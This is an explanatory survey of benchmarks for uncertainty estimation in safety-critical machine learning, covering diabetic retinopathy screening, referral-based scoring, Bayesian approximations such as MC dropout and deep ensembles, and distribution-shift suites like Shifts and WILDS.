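# Benchmarks for Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Prediction: Design, Findings and Limits

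## What must a model offer besides accuracy in a safety-critical task?

In a safety-critical task, such as driving a car or reading medical images for signs of disease, a wrong output can cause serious harm to people. Researchers compare machine-learning models for such tasks on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of data, tasks, rules and scores. The usual scores measure how often a model is right. The RETINA Benchmark, which Band, Rudner and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2021), also measures whether a model's uncertainty is highest on the cases it gets wrong. It assesses reliability, the degree to which, under the conditions of use, a model performs well and signals when it may be wrong.

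### A screening clinic

In 2025 a hospital in Lodi, Italy, ran its diabetic patients' retinal photographs through a program called DAIRET. In the intended workflow, a nurse takes two pictures of each eye, the program returns "suspected" or "not suspected", and the diabetologist reads the result during the visit and refers suspected patients to an eye specialist. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) compared the program's results for 1,051 patients with the grades of an ophthalmologist who had not seen those results. The program flagged 271 patients, including all 25 whose disease was advanced enough to need a specialist. This is a good result for a triage tool, though 25 cases are few (the confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 86.3%) and no patient in the sample had severe disease.

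DAIRET gives no probability and has no separate result for a picture too poor to read. It labels a photograph that fell just short of its threshold "not suspected", the same as a photograph of a plainly healthy eye, so the doctor cannot tell which of the 780 "not suspected" results deserve a second look.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina. About one in three people with diabetes has it, and clinics screen for it because the early stages can leave sight unaffected. Doctors grade it in five steps, which the usual datasets number from 0 to 4. In the International Council of Ophthalmology's *ICO Guidelines for Diabetic Eye Care* (2017), an eye with no abnormalities has no apparent retinopathy (grade 0), and an eye with only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, has mild retinopathy (grade 1). Other signs, such as small bleeds or fatty deposits,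 make it moderate (grade 2). Severe disease (grade 3) means extensive bleeding in every quadrant of the retina or marked changes in its vessels, and proliferative disease (grade 4) means that new vessels have grown or that blood has leaked in front of the retina. The guidelines require referral to an ophthalmologist from grade 2 upward, while an eye at grade 1 needs only another examination some months later. RETINA and its forerunners use the same threshold to turn the five grades into a yes-or-no question, which is whether the eye is at grade 2 or above.

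### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each classify 1,000 photographs and get 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. Each model also gives every answer a predictive uncertainty, a number for how uncertain the answer is. The clinic's specialist has time to check 200 photographs and picks the 200 with the highest uncertainty.

With the first model, 80 of the 100 errors are among those 200. If the specialist corrects them, 20 errors remain among the 800 photographs that nobody rechecks, and accuracy there is 97.5%. The second model makes its errors with full confidence, so all 100 remain among the 800, and accuracy there is 87.5%. The specialist would have done better by picking 200 photographs at random, which would have left about 80 errors and an accuracy of 90%.

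These models score equally on accuracy, but only the first can work with a doctor. The doctor is the safeguard, and uses the model's uncertainty to decide which cases need attention. Band and colleagues observe that when a model misses a diseased eye and reports low uncertainty, the expert has no chance to catch the mistake. An uncertain answer can prompt a second reading, another image or a confirmatory test, as Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues note in *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging.

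The specialist in the example was practising selective prediction, in which the model's answer stands for the cases where it is least uncertain and a person decides the rest. The referral rate is the share of cases that go to the expert, and the coverage is the share that the model keeps. A clinic can derive the referral rate from its available expert hours, or it can set an uncertainty threshold and refer every case above it. In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) suggest a third option, a priority list that a hospital works through as far as its resources allow.

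People often confuse calibration with the ability to pick out errors. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, stress that calibration is independent of accuracy. Calibration is also not enough for deciding which patients to refer. About 19% of the test photographs in EyePACS, the American collection behind RETINA, show disease of grade 2 or above. A model that returned 0.19 for every photograph would be almost perfectly calibrated on that collection but would give no reason to refer one patient before another. Temperature scaling, the common fix for a miscalibrated network, divides the network's raw scores by a single constant. In a yes-or-no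 task, this changes the stated probabilities but not their order of certainty, so the same patients go to the specialist at any given referral rate.

All of this can hold on one hospital's photographs and fail on another's. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, such as a different camera, a different population or a stage of disease that the training set lacked. Errors tend to become more frequent under a shift, so the model's uncertainty should rise too. Test data from the same source as the training data are called in-domain data. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn that calibration on in-domain data gives no protection under a shift, so a network with well-calibrated probabilities can still become confidently wrong.

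### Doubt from the data and doubt from the model

A model can be unsure of a photograph for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when the picture is blurred or the eye is on the border between grade 1 and grade 2, where experts themselves differ. More training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, as when the photograph shows a kind of bleeding that was absent from the training set, and more examples of the right kind would reduce it. A nurse can retake a blurred photograph, but an unfamiliar lesion needs an expert to examine it, and the model later needs better training data.

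Researchers estimate the epistemic part by comparing several models that all fit the training data plausibly well. Where the data settle the matter, the models should agree. Let $p_1, \dots, p_N$ be the probabilities of disease that $N$ such models assign to one photograph, and let $H$ be the entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$, a coin toss, and 0 at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. The standard decomposition is then

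$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\Big)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the individual models' predictions plus $I$, the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. $I$ is how much the entropy would fall, on average, if one knew which model to use. It is zero when all the models give the same probability.

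Each row of the table shows two models whose predictions average 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

| Predictions of the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

In the first row, both models give the photograph a probability of 0.5, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, one model gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, so each is nearly certain but they disagree. Each of these predictions has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, which leaves 0.71 of the total 1 bit for the disagreement.

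In the third row, the two models also give opposite verdicts, one below 0.5 and one above, yet the formula classifies almost all of their uncertainty as aleatoric. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the known defects of mutual information, which stays low when models disagree but each is uncertain. They also call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either aleatoric or epistemic depending on the kind of model and its inputs. According to *Position* (2026), the usual interpretation of the two terms assumes that the chosen family of models can represent the true process.

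Using only a few models creates a further difficulty. If five networks are each completely certain, their predictions can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic term can only be 0, 0.72 or 0.97 bits. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out such constraints in general and concluded that the two terms do not vary independently when the aleatoric term is small. They also trained networks of increasing size on two standard sets of small images, holding back some classes of object. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to roughly 20% in the largest networks, although none of them had seen the missing classes. The aleatoric term often detected those classes better than the epistemic term did, contrary to what their names imply.

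The difficulty of separating the two kinds of uncertainty does limited harm to referral. Either kind can produce a wrong diagnosis, so Band and colleagues rank patients by total uncertainty, which is the same however it is divided. The split matters more to someone deciding whether to retake photographs or collect new training data.

### Where the estimates come from

An ordinary neural network has one fixed setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers that training tunes. Its last step converts a raw score into a number between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the network's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, call this reading erroneous. They give the example of a network whose raw score keeps rising outside the range of its training data, so that a point far from that data gets a probability of 1. The decomposition supports the same conclusion,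 because a single model's average prediction is the prediction itself, so the two entropies are equal and the epistemic term is zero for every photograph, however unusual. A single network's output can show that a picture resembles both healthy and diseased eyes in the training set, but not that other networks that fit the same data equally well would have answered differently.

A Bayesian neural network supplies those other answers by replacing the single setting of the weights with a posterior, a probability distribution over settings given the training data. It then averages the predictions over that distribution. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it. One approximation, mean-field variational inference, gives each weight its own independent bell curve. Training adjusts the centre and width of each curve to fit the data, while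 penalising departure from a distribution chosen in advance. At prediction time the program draws several complete sets of weights from the curves, runs the photograph through each and averages the results. Storing two numbers per weight doubles the size of the model, so Filos and colleagues had to shrink their network's layers to keep the comparison with other methods fair.

MC dropout, the method of Gal and Ghahramani, needs much less computation. Dropout is an older training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step to keep the network from fitting the training set too closely. Practitioners normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, passed the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and used the average as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. They proved that this amounts to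 approximate Bayesian inference, and it works on networks already trained with dropout. The sampled networks are all similar, however, a weakness MC dropout shares with mean-field inference. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that both methods explore the area around one solution and therefore tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

A deep ensemble avoids that problem by combining several networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the networks separately, five by default, and average their probabilities. Each network trains on the whole training set, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of model, made the results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The separately trained networks reach quite different solutions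 that fit the training data about equally well but tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but note that their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. An ensemble of five also needs five times the computing and storage of a single network.

### Uncertainty as a reason to call the doctor

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied MC dropout to retinal photographs. By their account, neural networks for medical use came without any risk management at the time. The team trained networks on photographs from a public competition, which supplied 35,126 images for training and 53,576 for testing, and measured uncertainty as the spread of the sampled predictions. One healthy eye received an average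 disease probability of 0.36 with a spread of 0.14, a correct but uncertain prediction. Another photograph received 0.68 with a spread of 0.27, and that prediction was wrong.

On the full test set, the network that looked for disease of grade 1 or above was right about 87% of the time. When the researchers set aside the most uncertain 20% of photographs for referral, accuracy on the rest rose to at least 90%, while setting aside a random 20% left it unchanged. They also measured AUC, the chance that a random diseased case receives a higher score than a random healthy one. Referring the most uncertain 30% raised AUC from 0.889 to 0.918 for this task, and from 0.927 to 0.956 for detecting grade 2 or above.

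Leibig and colleagues repeated the referrals using the network's ordinary output, with dropout off, and treated probabilities near 0.5 as doubtful. For disease of grade 1 or above, this did worse than referring patients at random at referral rates up to about 30%. Of the two models in the clinic, the one whose errors are confident is therefore a real possibility.

MC dropout's choice of photographs to refer also made clinical sense. A doctor would want a closer look at patients with one healthy eye and one diseased eye. With the threshold on the spread at 0.2, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of the referred images and about 8% of the retained ones, although the network saw only one eye at a time.

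Uncertainty was less reliable for identifying unfamiliar images. The researchers gave the networks about 49,000 everyday photographs containing no retina, which should have produced extreme uncertainty. Average uncertainty was higher for these than for retinal photographs, more clearly so in the easier task of detecting grade 2 or above. But many retinal photographs were uncertain too, and the two groups overlapped too much for uncertainty to separate them cleanly. A second network, trained to recognise the features of ordinary retinal photographs, separated them far better.

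## What was wrong with the older tests of uncertainty?

Leibig and colleagues measured uncertainty on real photographs of eyes, which was unusual in 2017. Bayesian deep learning is the field that develops Bayesian neural networks and their approximations, and its researchers usually tested new methods on small tables of numbers from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI).

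### The UCI regression test

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) set up the version of the test that others copied. The task is regression, or predicting a number instead of a class. Each row of a table describes one object, such as a batch of concrete, and the network predicts one quantity, such as the concrete's strength. The paper used ten tables, but later work often dropped the largest, which has 515,345 rows and 90 inputs. The other nine have between 308 and 45,730 rows and between 4 and 16 inputs.

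The network has one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest tables. For the Boston house price table, which has 13 inputs, the network has 751 weights. Researchers train it on a random 90% of the rows, test it on the remaining 10%, and average the results over 20 such splits.

They report two scores. One is the root mean squared error, the typical distance between prediction and truth. The other is the log-likelihood, which also depends on the uncertainty. If the network predicts a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, and the true value is $y$, the score for that row is

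$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

and higher is better. Suppose the truth is 22 and the prediction 20. With a width of 2, which fits an error of that size, the score is −2.11. A width of 0.5 is far too narrow and gives −8.23, while an overcautious width of 10 gives −3.24.

Neither score depends on how long a method takes or whether it would work on a larger network, so a method can score well even if it is too slow for large problems. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is one example. It draws settings of the weights that, given enough time, follow the true posterior, so many researchers treat it as the gold standard. But it normally works through the whole training set at every step and needs careful tuning for each problem. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Li and colleagues, 2016) included HMC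 in a comparison of 16 models on the ten tables. HMC took about three days on the table of 45,730 protein structures and could not handle the largest table, yet its average rank by log-likelihood was 8.80, well ahead of MC dropout at 12.10. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) later applied HMC to modern image networks, but only by spreading the work over hundreds of specialised chips.

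Researchers often take a high log-likelihood as a sign that a method has approximated the posterior well. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives counterexamples, and shows that log-likelihood and squared error can rank the same forecasts differently even in linear regression. In Bui and colleagues' results, for example, a sampling method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, applied to one-layer networks had an average rank of 4.80 by error and 12.50 by log-likelihood.

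### An old baseline with more training

Researchers also trained their networks for different lengths of time. Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained each network for 40 passes over its training data, and Gal and Ghahramani did the same for their published UCI results on MC dropout. Several later groups trained their new methods until results stopped improving, then compared them with baselines from the 40-pass experiments.

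Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (*On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, 2018) trained MC dropout for 4,000 passes instead of 40. On the building energy efficiency table, its error fell from 1.66 to 1.08, and then to 0.54 after they also tuned the dropout rate and the assumed noise. This matched the error of VMG, a more elaborate method whose inventors had compared it with the 40-pass figure. On the yacht table, dropout's error fell from 1.11 to 0.67, slightly below VMG's 0.71.

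Mukhoti and colleagues judged dropout better than three of its four newer rivals across nine tabular datasets, and a close second to the fourth. One of the three beaten rivals was still clearly ahead in log-likelihood on the naval propulsion dataset. Gal, one of the colleagues, had a stake in the outcome as co-inventor of MC dropout, but the rivals' figures came from their own papers. Earlier papers had therefore presented several methods as the best available when those methods had only had more training.

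This fault lies more in how people used the tables than in the tables themselves. Mukhoti and colleagues asked researchers to train every method under identical conditions, but did not ask them to stop using UCI.

### From tables to retinas

Filos and colleagues at Oxford, including Gal, did want a replacement. They used the same photographs as Leibig's team and held out a fifth of the 35,126 training images for tuning. The task was again to detect eye disease of grade 2 or above. They resized each photograph to 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, giving 786,432 input numbers. The networks were variants of VGG, a standard design for image recognition, with about 2.5 million weights.

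For each method, the team trained nine models from different random seeds. Fewer than one photograph in five shows disease at this level, so they gave the rarer class more weight in training. They then ranked the test photographs by total uncertainty, referred the most uncertain to an imagined expert, and scored the model on the rest.

Two of the comparisons served as controls. One referred patients at random. The other, labelled "ordinary network" below, used the same networks trained for MC dropout but left dropout off at test time, so any difference from MC dropout comes from the prediction method, not the training. The team also tried an ensemble of dropout networks.

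Another test ran the same trained models on photographs from India, which came from different patients and equipment. The table gives AUC and accuracy in percent, with all photographs kept and with half of them referred.

| Method | AUC, all kept | AUC, half referred | Accuracy, half referred | India: AUC, all kept | India: AUC, half referred | India: accuracy, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
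| Ensemble of dropout networks | 82.5 | 88.1 | 92.4 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 87.1 |
| MC dropout | 82.1 | 87.8 | 91.3 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.9 | 76.2 | 80.8 | 84.3 |
| Mean-field inference | 82.1 | 86.6 | 88.1 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| Ordinary network | 82.0 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 73.8 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
| Random referral | 82.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 |

With no referral, the methods have nearly the same AUC on the American photographs, so a test of AUC alone would not have distinguished them. Referring half the photographs raises the AUC of MC dropout by 5.7 points, but that of the same networks with dropout turned off by only 2.9.

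Before any patients are referred to an expert, every method's AUC is 5 to 8 points lower on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Even when the best method refers half the Indian patients, its AUC only rises to about what it was on the American photographs without referrals.

These were weak classifiers. Leibig and colleagues had reached an AUC of 92.7% on the same question by starting from networks already trained on other images, whereas Filos and colleagues started from random weights. High accuracy is also easy to reach here, because a program that called every eye healthy would be right about 81% of the time on the American test set. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how uncertainty methods compare than of what a screening program can do.

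### Did the ranking really reverse?

Filos and colleagues also concluded that UCI puts the methods in the wrong order. The ranking by Bui and colleagues places mean-field inference (7.50) ahead of MC dropout (12.10), but dropout did better on retinal photographs. Filos and colleagues suggest that years of tuning on simple tables had fitted some methods' uncertainty to those tables.

The ranking is poor evidence for this. The 7.50 is for a network with two hidden layers, whereas the dropout figure is for a network with one and was copied from the 40-pass experiments. With one layer, mean-field inference ranks 9.00, and an older version of it ranks last at 15.10. The list does not include deep ensembles. Some of the mean-field figures are also hard to believe. On the protein table, the two-layer network has an error of 0.39, while the methods compared by Mukhoti and colleagues all have errors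 between 3.94 and 4.39.

The UCI results in Filos and colleagues' own paper show the opposite. Mean-field inference has a worse log-likelihood than MC dropout on seven of nine datasets, often by a wide margin (−7.54 against −2.80 for the power plant). Filos and colleagues credit both sets of figures to Mukhoti and colleagues, whose paper contains no mean-field results. The dropout figures match that paper's 40-pass column, which Mukhoti and colleagues had called unrepresentative. With their tuned results instead, dropout is ahead on eight of the nine datasets. *BALI* (2024) covers seven of the datasets and reports dropout ahead of mean-field inference on six and practically level on the seventh.

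So dropout probably beats mean-field inference on both UCI and the retinal photographs, and the claimed reversal does not hold for this pair of methods. The retinal gap is modest. With half the American photographs referred, it is 1.2 points of AUC, about the size of the standard errors, though the gap in accuracy and the gaps on the Indian photographs are clearer. The mean-field network also had to use narrower layers.

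Two criticisms of the older tests still hold, one about scale and one about stability. HMC can rank above dropout on the UCI datasets, although nobody could use it routinely on photographs of about a quarter of a million pixels each. The ranking of dropout and mean-field inference on the same datasets changed with the group that ran the tests, the length of training and the number of layers, so it was never a sound basis for choosing between them.

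Theory also gives a reason to doubt that one-layer networks test mean-field inference fairly. The method restricts networks by assuming that their weights are independent. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) proved in *Liberty or Depth* that deep networks with independent weights can produce similar distributions over functions to those of shallower networks with correlated weights. The restriction should therefore matter less in a deep network, so UCI may make the method look worse than it would be in use, whereas Filos and colleagues alleged the opposite bias.

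### Digits, small pictures and artificial damage

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the strongest of the earlier comparisons, gives better evidence that a toy test can mislead. The team, from Google and DeepMind, tested methods on images, text and clicks on online ads, and made the test data increasingly different from the training data.

Their simplest images were handwritten digits from MNIST, which they rotated or moved sideways. Mean-field inference had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits, but under strong shift it gave much better probabilities than any other method and was less often confidently wrong. Deep ensembles did best on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand classes. The researchers found mean-field inference hard to get working on ImageNet and on networks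 for text. On the advertising data, with 37 million examples, it did so badly that they left it out of the plots. Testing only on shifted MNIST digits would therefore have favoured a method that failed at larger scale.

Ovadia and colleagues also found that uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted data but lost its advantage under shift, and on the advertising data it was worse than no correction. Deep ensembles performed best overall, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them, so size alone did not explain the advantage.

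The shifts in this study were mostly artificial. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the team applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. For the advertisements, they replaced categories at random. Distortions are convenient because an experimenter can set their strength exactly and apply them to any picture, but the change from one clinic to another is not a distortion of known strength.

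Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, checked whether artificial damage is a good substitute for natural change. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on any test set, so the team first worked out what accuracy on shifted photographs one would expect from a model's accuracy on ordinary ones. They call this expected value $\beta$, and measured only the excess:

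$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

A model with $\rho = 0$ does exactly as well on the shifted photographs as its ordinary accuracy predicts. Robustness to artificial damage was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural differences between photographs, and most techniques meant to increase robustness did not help with natural differences. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which in the better cases added one or two points on newly collected test sets.

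Taori and colleagues measured accuracy, not uncertainty, so they did not show that artificial shifts are a poor test of uncertainty methods, though the problem probably extends to uncertainty too. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) partly answered their criticism by finding that some selections of artificial distortions predict natural robustness much better than others. This suggests that a carefully chosen set could still be useful.

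### Real data with the wrong scores

Real data does not help much if the scores ignore uncertainty or the comparison covers too few methods. Band and colleagues made this complaint about existing benchmarks when they built RETINA to succeed the test by Filos and colleagues. One benchmark used real data for object detection but compared only two methods, neither of which could estimate epistemic uncertainty. WILDS, a collection of naturally shifted datasets, did not score uncertainty. Others, including Fishyscapes, which tests whether a model notices unexpected objects on the road, had suitable methods and real shifts, but Band and colleagues objected to their scores, such as average precision and log-likelihood.

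The objection is too strong for log-likelihood, which depends directly on the stated probabilities and is used by Ovadia and colleagues to judge uncertainty. But log-likelihood combines accuracy and uncertainty in one number, and a clinic cannot use it to work out how many errors would remain after referring a fifth of its patients.

Band and colleagues were nearly as critical of the 2019 retinal test. It compared only two variational methods (mean-field inference and MC dropout), did not test them on disease more severe than the training cases, and used a network with about a tenth as many weights as the one they chose for RETINA.

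### The case for small tests

In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue that failure on a very simple problem may expose a basic fault in a method, even though success proves little. Their problems have two inputs and two classes, and a randomly generated network produces the labels. Evaluating a plain network on all of them takes less than three hours on an ordinary processor. The generator can supply unlimited new problems, so researchers cannot gradually fit their methods to a fixed test set, as they can with the UCI tables.

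The testbed also evaluates joint predictions, which the retinal tests leave out. Suppose one coin is fair and a second is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For a single toss, the right prediction is 50% heads for both. For two tosses, the chance of two heads is a quarter with the fair coin and half with the other. Only the joint prediction shows that one toss would settle all doubt about the second coin, and so distinguishes its epistemic uncertainty from the fair coin's aleatoric uncertainty.

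Osband and colleagues found that the usual methods hardly differed from a well-tuned plain network on single predictions. They then measured the loss on joint predictions of ten labels, where lower is better. The plain network had a loss of 1.367, and MC dropout (1.347), deep ensembles (1.356) and mean-field inference (1.375) were about the same. A sampling method related to HMC reached 0.947 but needed far more computation. The researchers also found that the quality of joint predictions, unlike that of single predictions, correlated with better decisions in a task where the program learns by trial and error.

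Small networks also let researchers compare a method with something close to the right answer. *ELBOing Stein* (2024) compares its method with a form of HMC on the UCI tables, which would be impractical for most image networks. It also splits the tables differently, training on the high and low values of an input and testing on the middle 10%, so the model has to predict across a gap in its data. The ranking of methods on small tables does sometimes carry over. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) compares ways of treating only part of a network's weights as uncertain, and finds the same ranking on four small UCI tables as on CIFAR-10 and the largest UCI table. The warning from MNIST still applies, though, because this result covers only one narrow family of methods.

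Researchers still use the UCI tables. *From Overfitting to Reliability* (2025) calls them the standard benchmark for Bayesian neural networks, and *Denoising Implicit Variational Inference* (2026) uses six of them with networks of 301 to 751 weights. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) at least addresses the complaint about scale, by plotting each method's average rank against the computing time it needs for training and for prediction.

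## What should a benchmark for safety-critical prediction contain?

The faults of older benchmarks suggest seven goals for a replacement. It should use a task that people actually perform, test models under a data shift that occurs in practice, and score them on how well they support the decision they would be used for. Experts in the field should help choose the data and the scores. The rules should state whether researchers may tune on shifted data, and require them to tune every baseline properly and run it with several random seeds. An ordinary laboratory should be able to afford to run the benchmark. RETINA is one of several suites that researchers built along these lines between 2019 and 2022, and none fully meets all seven goals.

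### A task someone performs in earnest

A method that works on a toy problem can be hard to apply to a realistic one. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) tested uncertainty methods on street scenes from a car's camera. The network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person, and the method should give high uncertainty to objects outside those classes, such as a dog in the road. Most of the methods had previously been tested only on simple images. One of them, the Dirichlet prior network, is trained to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. On street scenes this training was often unstable, and it lowered the network's score for labelling ordinary pixels from 80.3 to 70.5.

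*Shifts* (Malinin, Band et al., 2021) takes its tasks from the services of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Models forecast temperature and precipitation from 123 weather features, translate English into Russian, or predict where the vehicles around a self-driving car will go in the next five seconds. The team wanted to cover tabular data, text and motion because earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of image classification. They defend the weather task as a stand-in for medical and financial tables, which are hard to obtain. Weather data drift over time, as patient records do, but a wrong temperature forecast rarely harms anyone.

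*Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added two tasks with higher stakes. One is to mark multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional brain scans, which doctors use to follow the disease. The other is to predict a cargo ship's engine power, where a bad estimate could leave the ship without fuel at sea.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from fields as different as wildlife monitoring and online reviews. The one closest to RETINA tests whether a model can detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The model takes an image of a small square of tissue and predicts whether the centre contains tumour.

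### A shift that occurs in the world

According to studies that *DISCERN* (2026) summarises, testing an intensive-care model at the hospital where it was trained overestimates its performance at other hospitals. The newer suites therefore split their data by place, time or conditions. The results in the table are for ensembles, except those for the tumour task, which are averages over single networks.

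| Task | Training data | Shifted test data | In-domain result | Shifted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | September to early April; tropical, dry and mild climates | Mid-May to early July; snow and polar climates | Error 1.52 °C | Error 2.37 °C |
| Translation | News and parliamentary text | Reddit posts | Quality score 30.1 | Quality score 21.5 |
| Vehicle motion | Moscow in dry weather | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some rain or snow | Distance error 0.78 | Distance error 1.01 |
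| Sclerosis lesions | 33 scans from four cities | 74 scans from Lausanne | Overlap score 71.4 | Overlap score 59.5 |
| Ship power | One ship, some wind speeds and periods | The same ship, other winds and periods | Error 1,243 kW | Error 1,895 kW |
| Tumour tissue | Three hospitals | Another hospital | Accuracy 93.2% | Accuracy 70.3% |

Fishyscapes shows how an artificial shift can mislead. Blum and colleagues pasted foreign objects into street photographs, and also used real photographs of small obstacles. They scored methods by average precision, roughly the share of flagged pixels that really are foreign, averaged over alarm thresholds. Their new method, which measures how unusual the network's internal features are, scored 78.9% on the pasted objects of March 2019. For June they pasted in new objects with more careful blending, and the same method fell to 41.9%. On the real obstacles it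 scored 4.3%. Some of that last drop is due to the obstacles' tiny size, since random guessing scores only 0.3% there. But the Dirichlet network scored 27.7% in March and 34.3% on the real obstacles, so the March test alone would have favoured the method that did worse on real obstacles.

A model may perform worse after a shift partly because the new data are harder. Counting heads of wheat, for example, is difficult in any densely planted field. To isolate the effect of the shift, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included the test regions and compared both models on the same test photographs. The second model scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%. For the tumour task they compared results on different hospitals' slides, so some of the 23-point drop may come from a harder test hospital.

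The same check kept a dataset of New York police stops out of WILDS. Models predicted who carried a weapon much worse for some racial groups and places. Training specifically on those groups and places did not help, so the researchers attributed the gap to noisier data. They also left out datasets whose shifts did little harm, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a change of setting is harmful.

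### Scores taken from the decision

Malinin and colleagues score a model as if it could consult a person. They sort its predictions by uncertainty and replace them with the right answers, least certain first. Let $E(r)$ be the average error over the whole test set after they have replaced a share $r$. The score is the area under that curve, and lower is better:

$$\text{R-AUC} = \int_0^1 E(r)\,dr$$

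Suppose a model makes four predictions with errors of 8, 4, 0 and 0, an average of 3. The benchmark replaces predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average error against the fraction replaced. A smaller area under this curve is better. If the largest errors are also the most uncertain, the average falls to 1 after one replacement and to 0 after two, and the area is 0.625. If the largest errors are the least uncertain, the area is 2.375. A second model with errors half as large (4, 2, 0 and 0) but uncertainty unrelated to them gets 0.75 on average, so the less accurate model can score better.

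On brain scans from the Lausanne patients, MC dropout marked lesions less accurately than the same networks used singly (an overlap score of 50.1 against 54.4) but had a better R-AUC (7.89 against 9.71, where lower is better). A hospital that can refer many scans to specialists might accept that trade-off, but one with few specialists should not. R-AUC does not distinguish between these hospitals because it averages over every referral rate from none to all.

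Researchers had often judged uncertainty measures by how well they separate shifted data from in-domain data, which can favour the wrong measure. In the temperature task, disagreement among the ensemble's members separated the two sets better than total uncertainty did, with an AUC of 78.3% against 66.0%. But total uncertainty was better at picking out poor forecasts, which is the relevant test for referral, scoring 52.4 against 49.8 on a related metric.

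*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 datasets of cell images, surgical video and brain scans to test how well methods recognise unfamiliar images. These include images that show the same medical conditions as the training data but come from a different scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues argue that where training data are scarce, detecting a change of scanner may achieve more than trying to make the model cope with it. Malinin and colleagues object to this kind of test because a model may still read an unfamiliar image correctly. A hospital needs this kind of detection to check whether a model suits its new scanner, but a clinic with limited specialist time needs to know which images the model misread, and *OpenMIBOOD* does not score that. Its comparison of 24 methods showed that a method chosen for its results on everyday photographs is likely to be a poor choice for medical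 images.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) gives another example of a misleadingly reassuring score. Heavy artificial blur and noise reduced a network's overlap score for marking regions in images from 0.764 to 0.186. The AUC for telling wrong pixels from right ones fell only from 0.765 to 0.655, still above chance. But referral could remove little of the error, because most pixels were now wrong.

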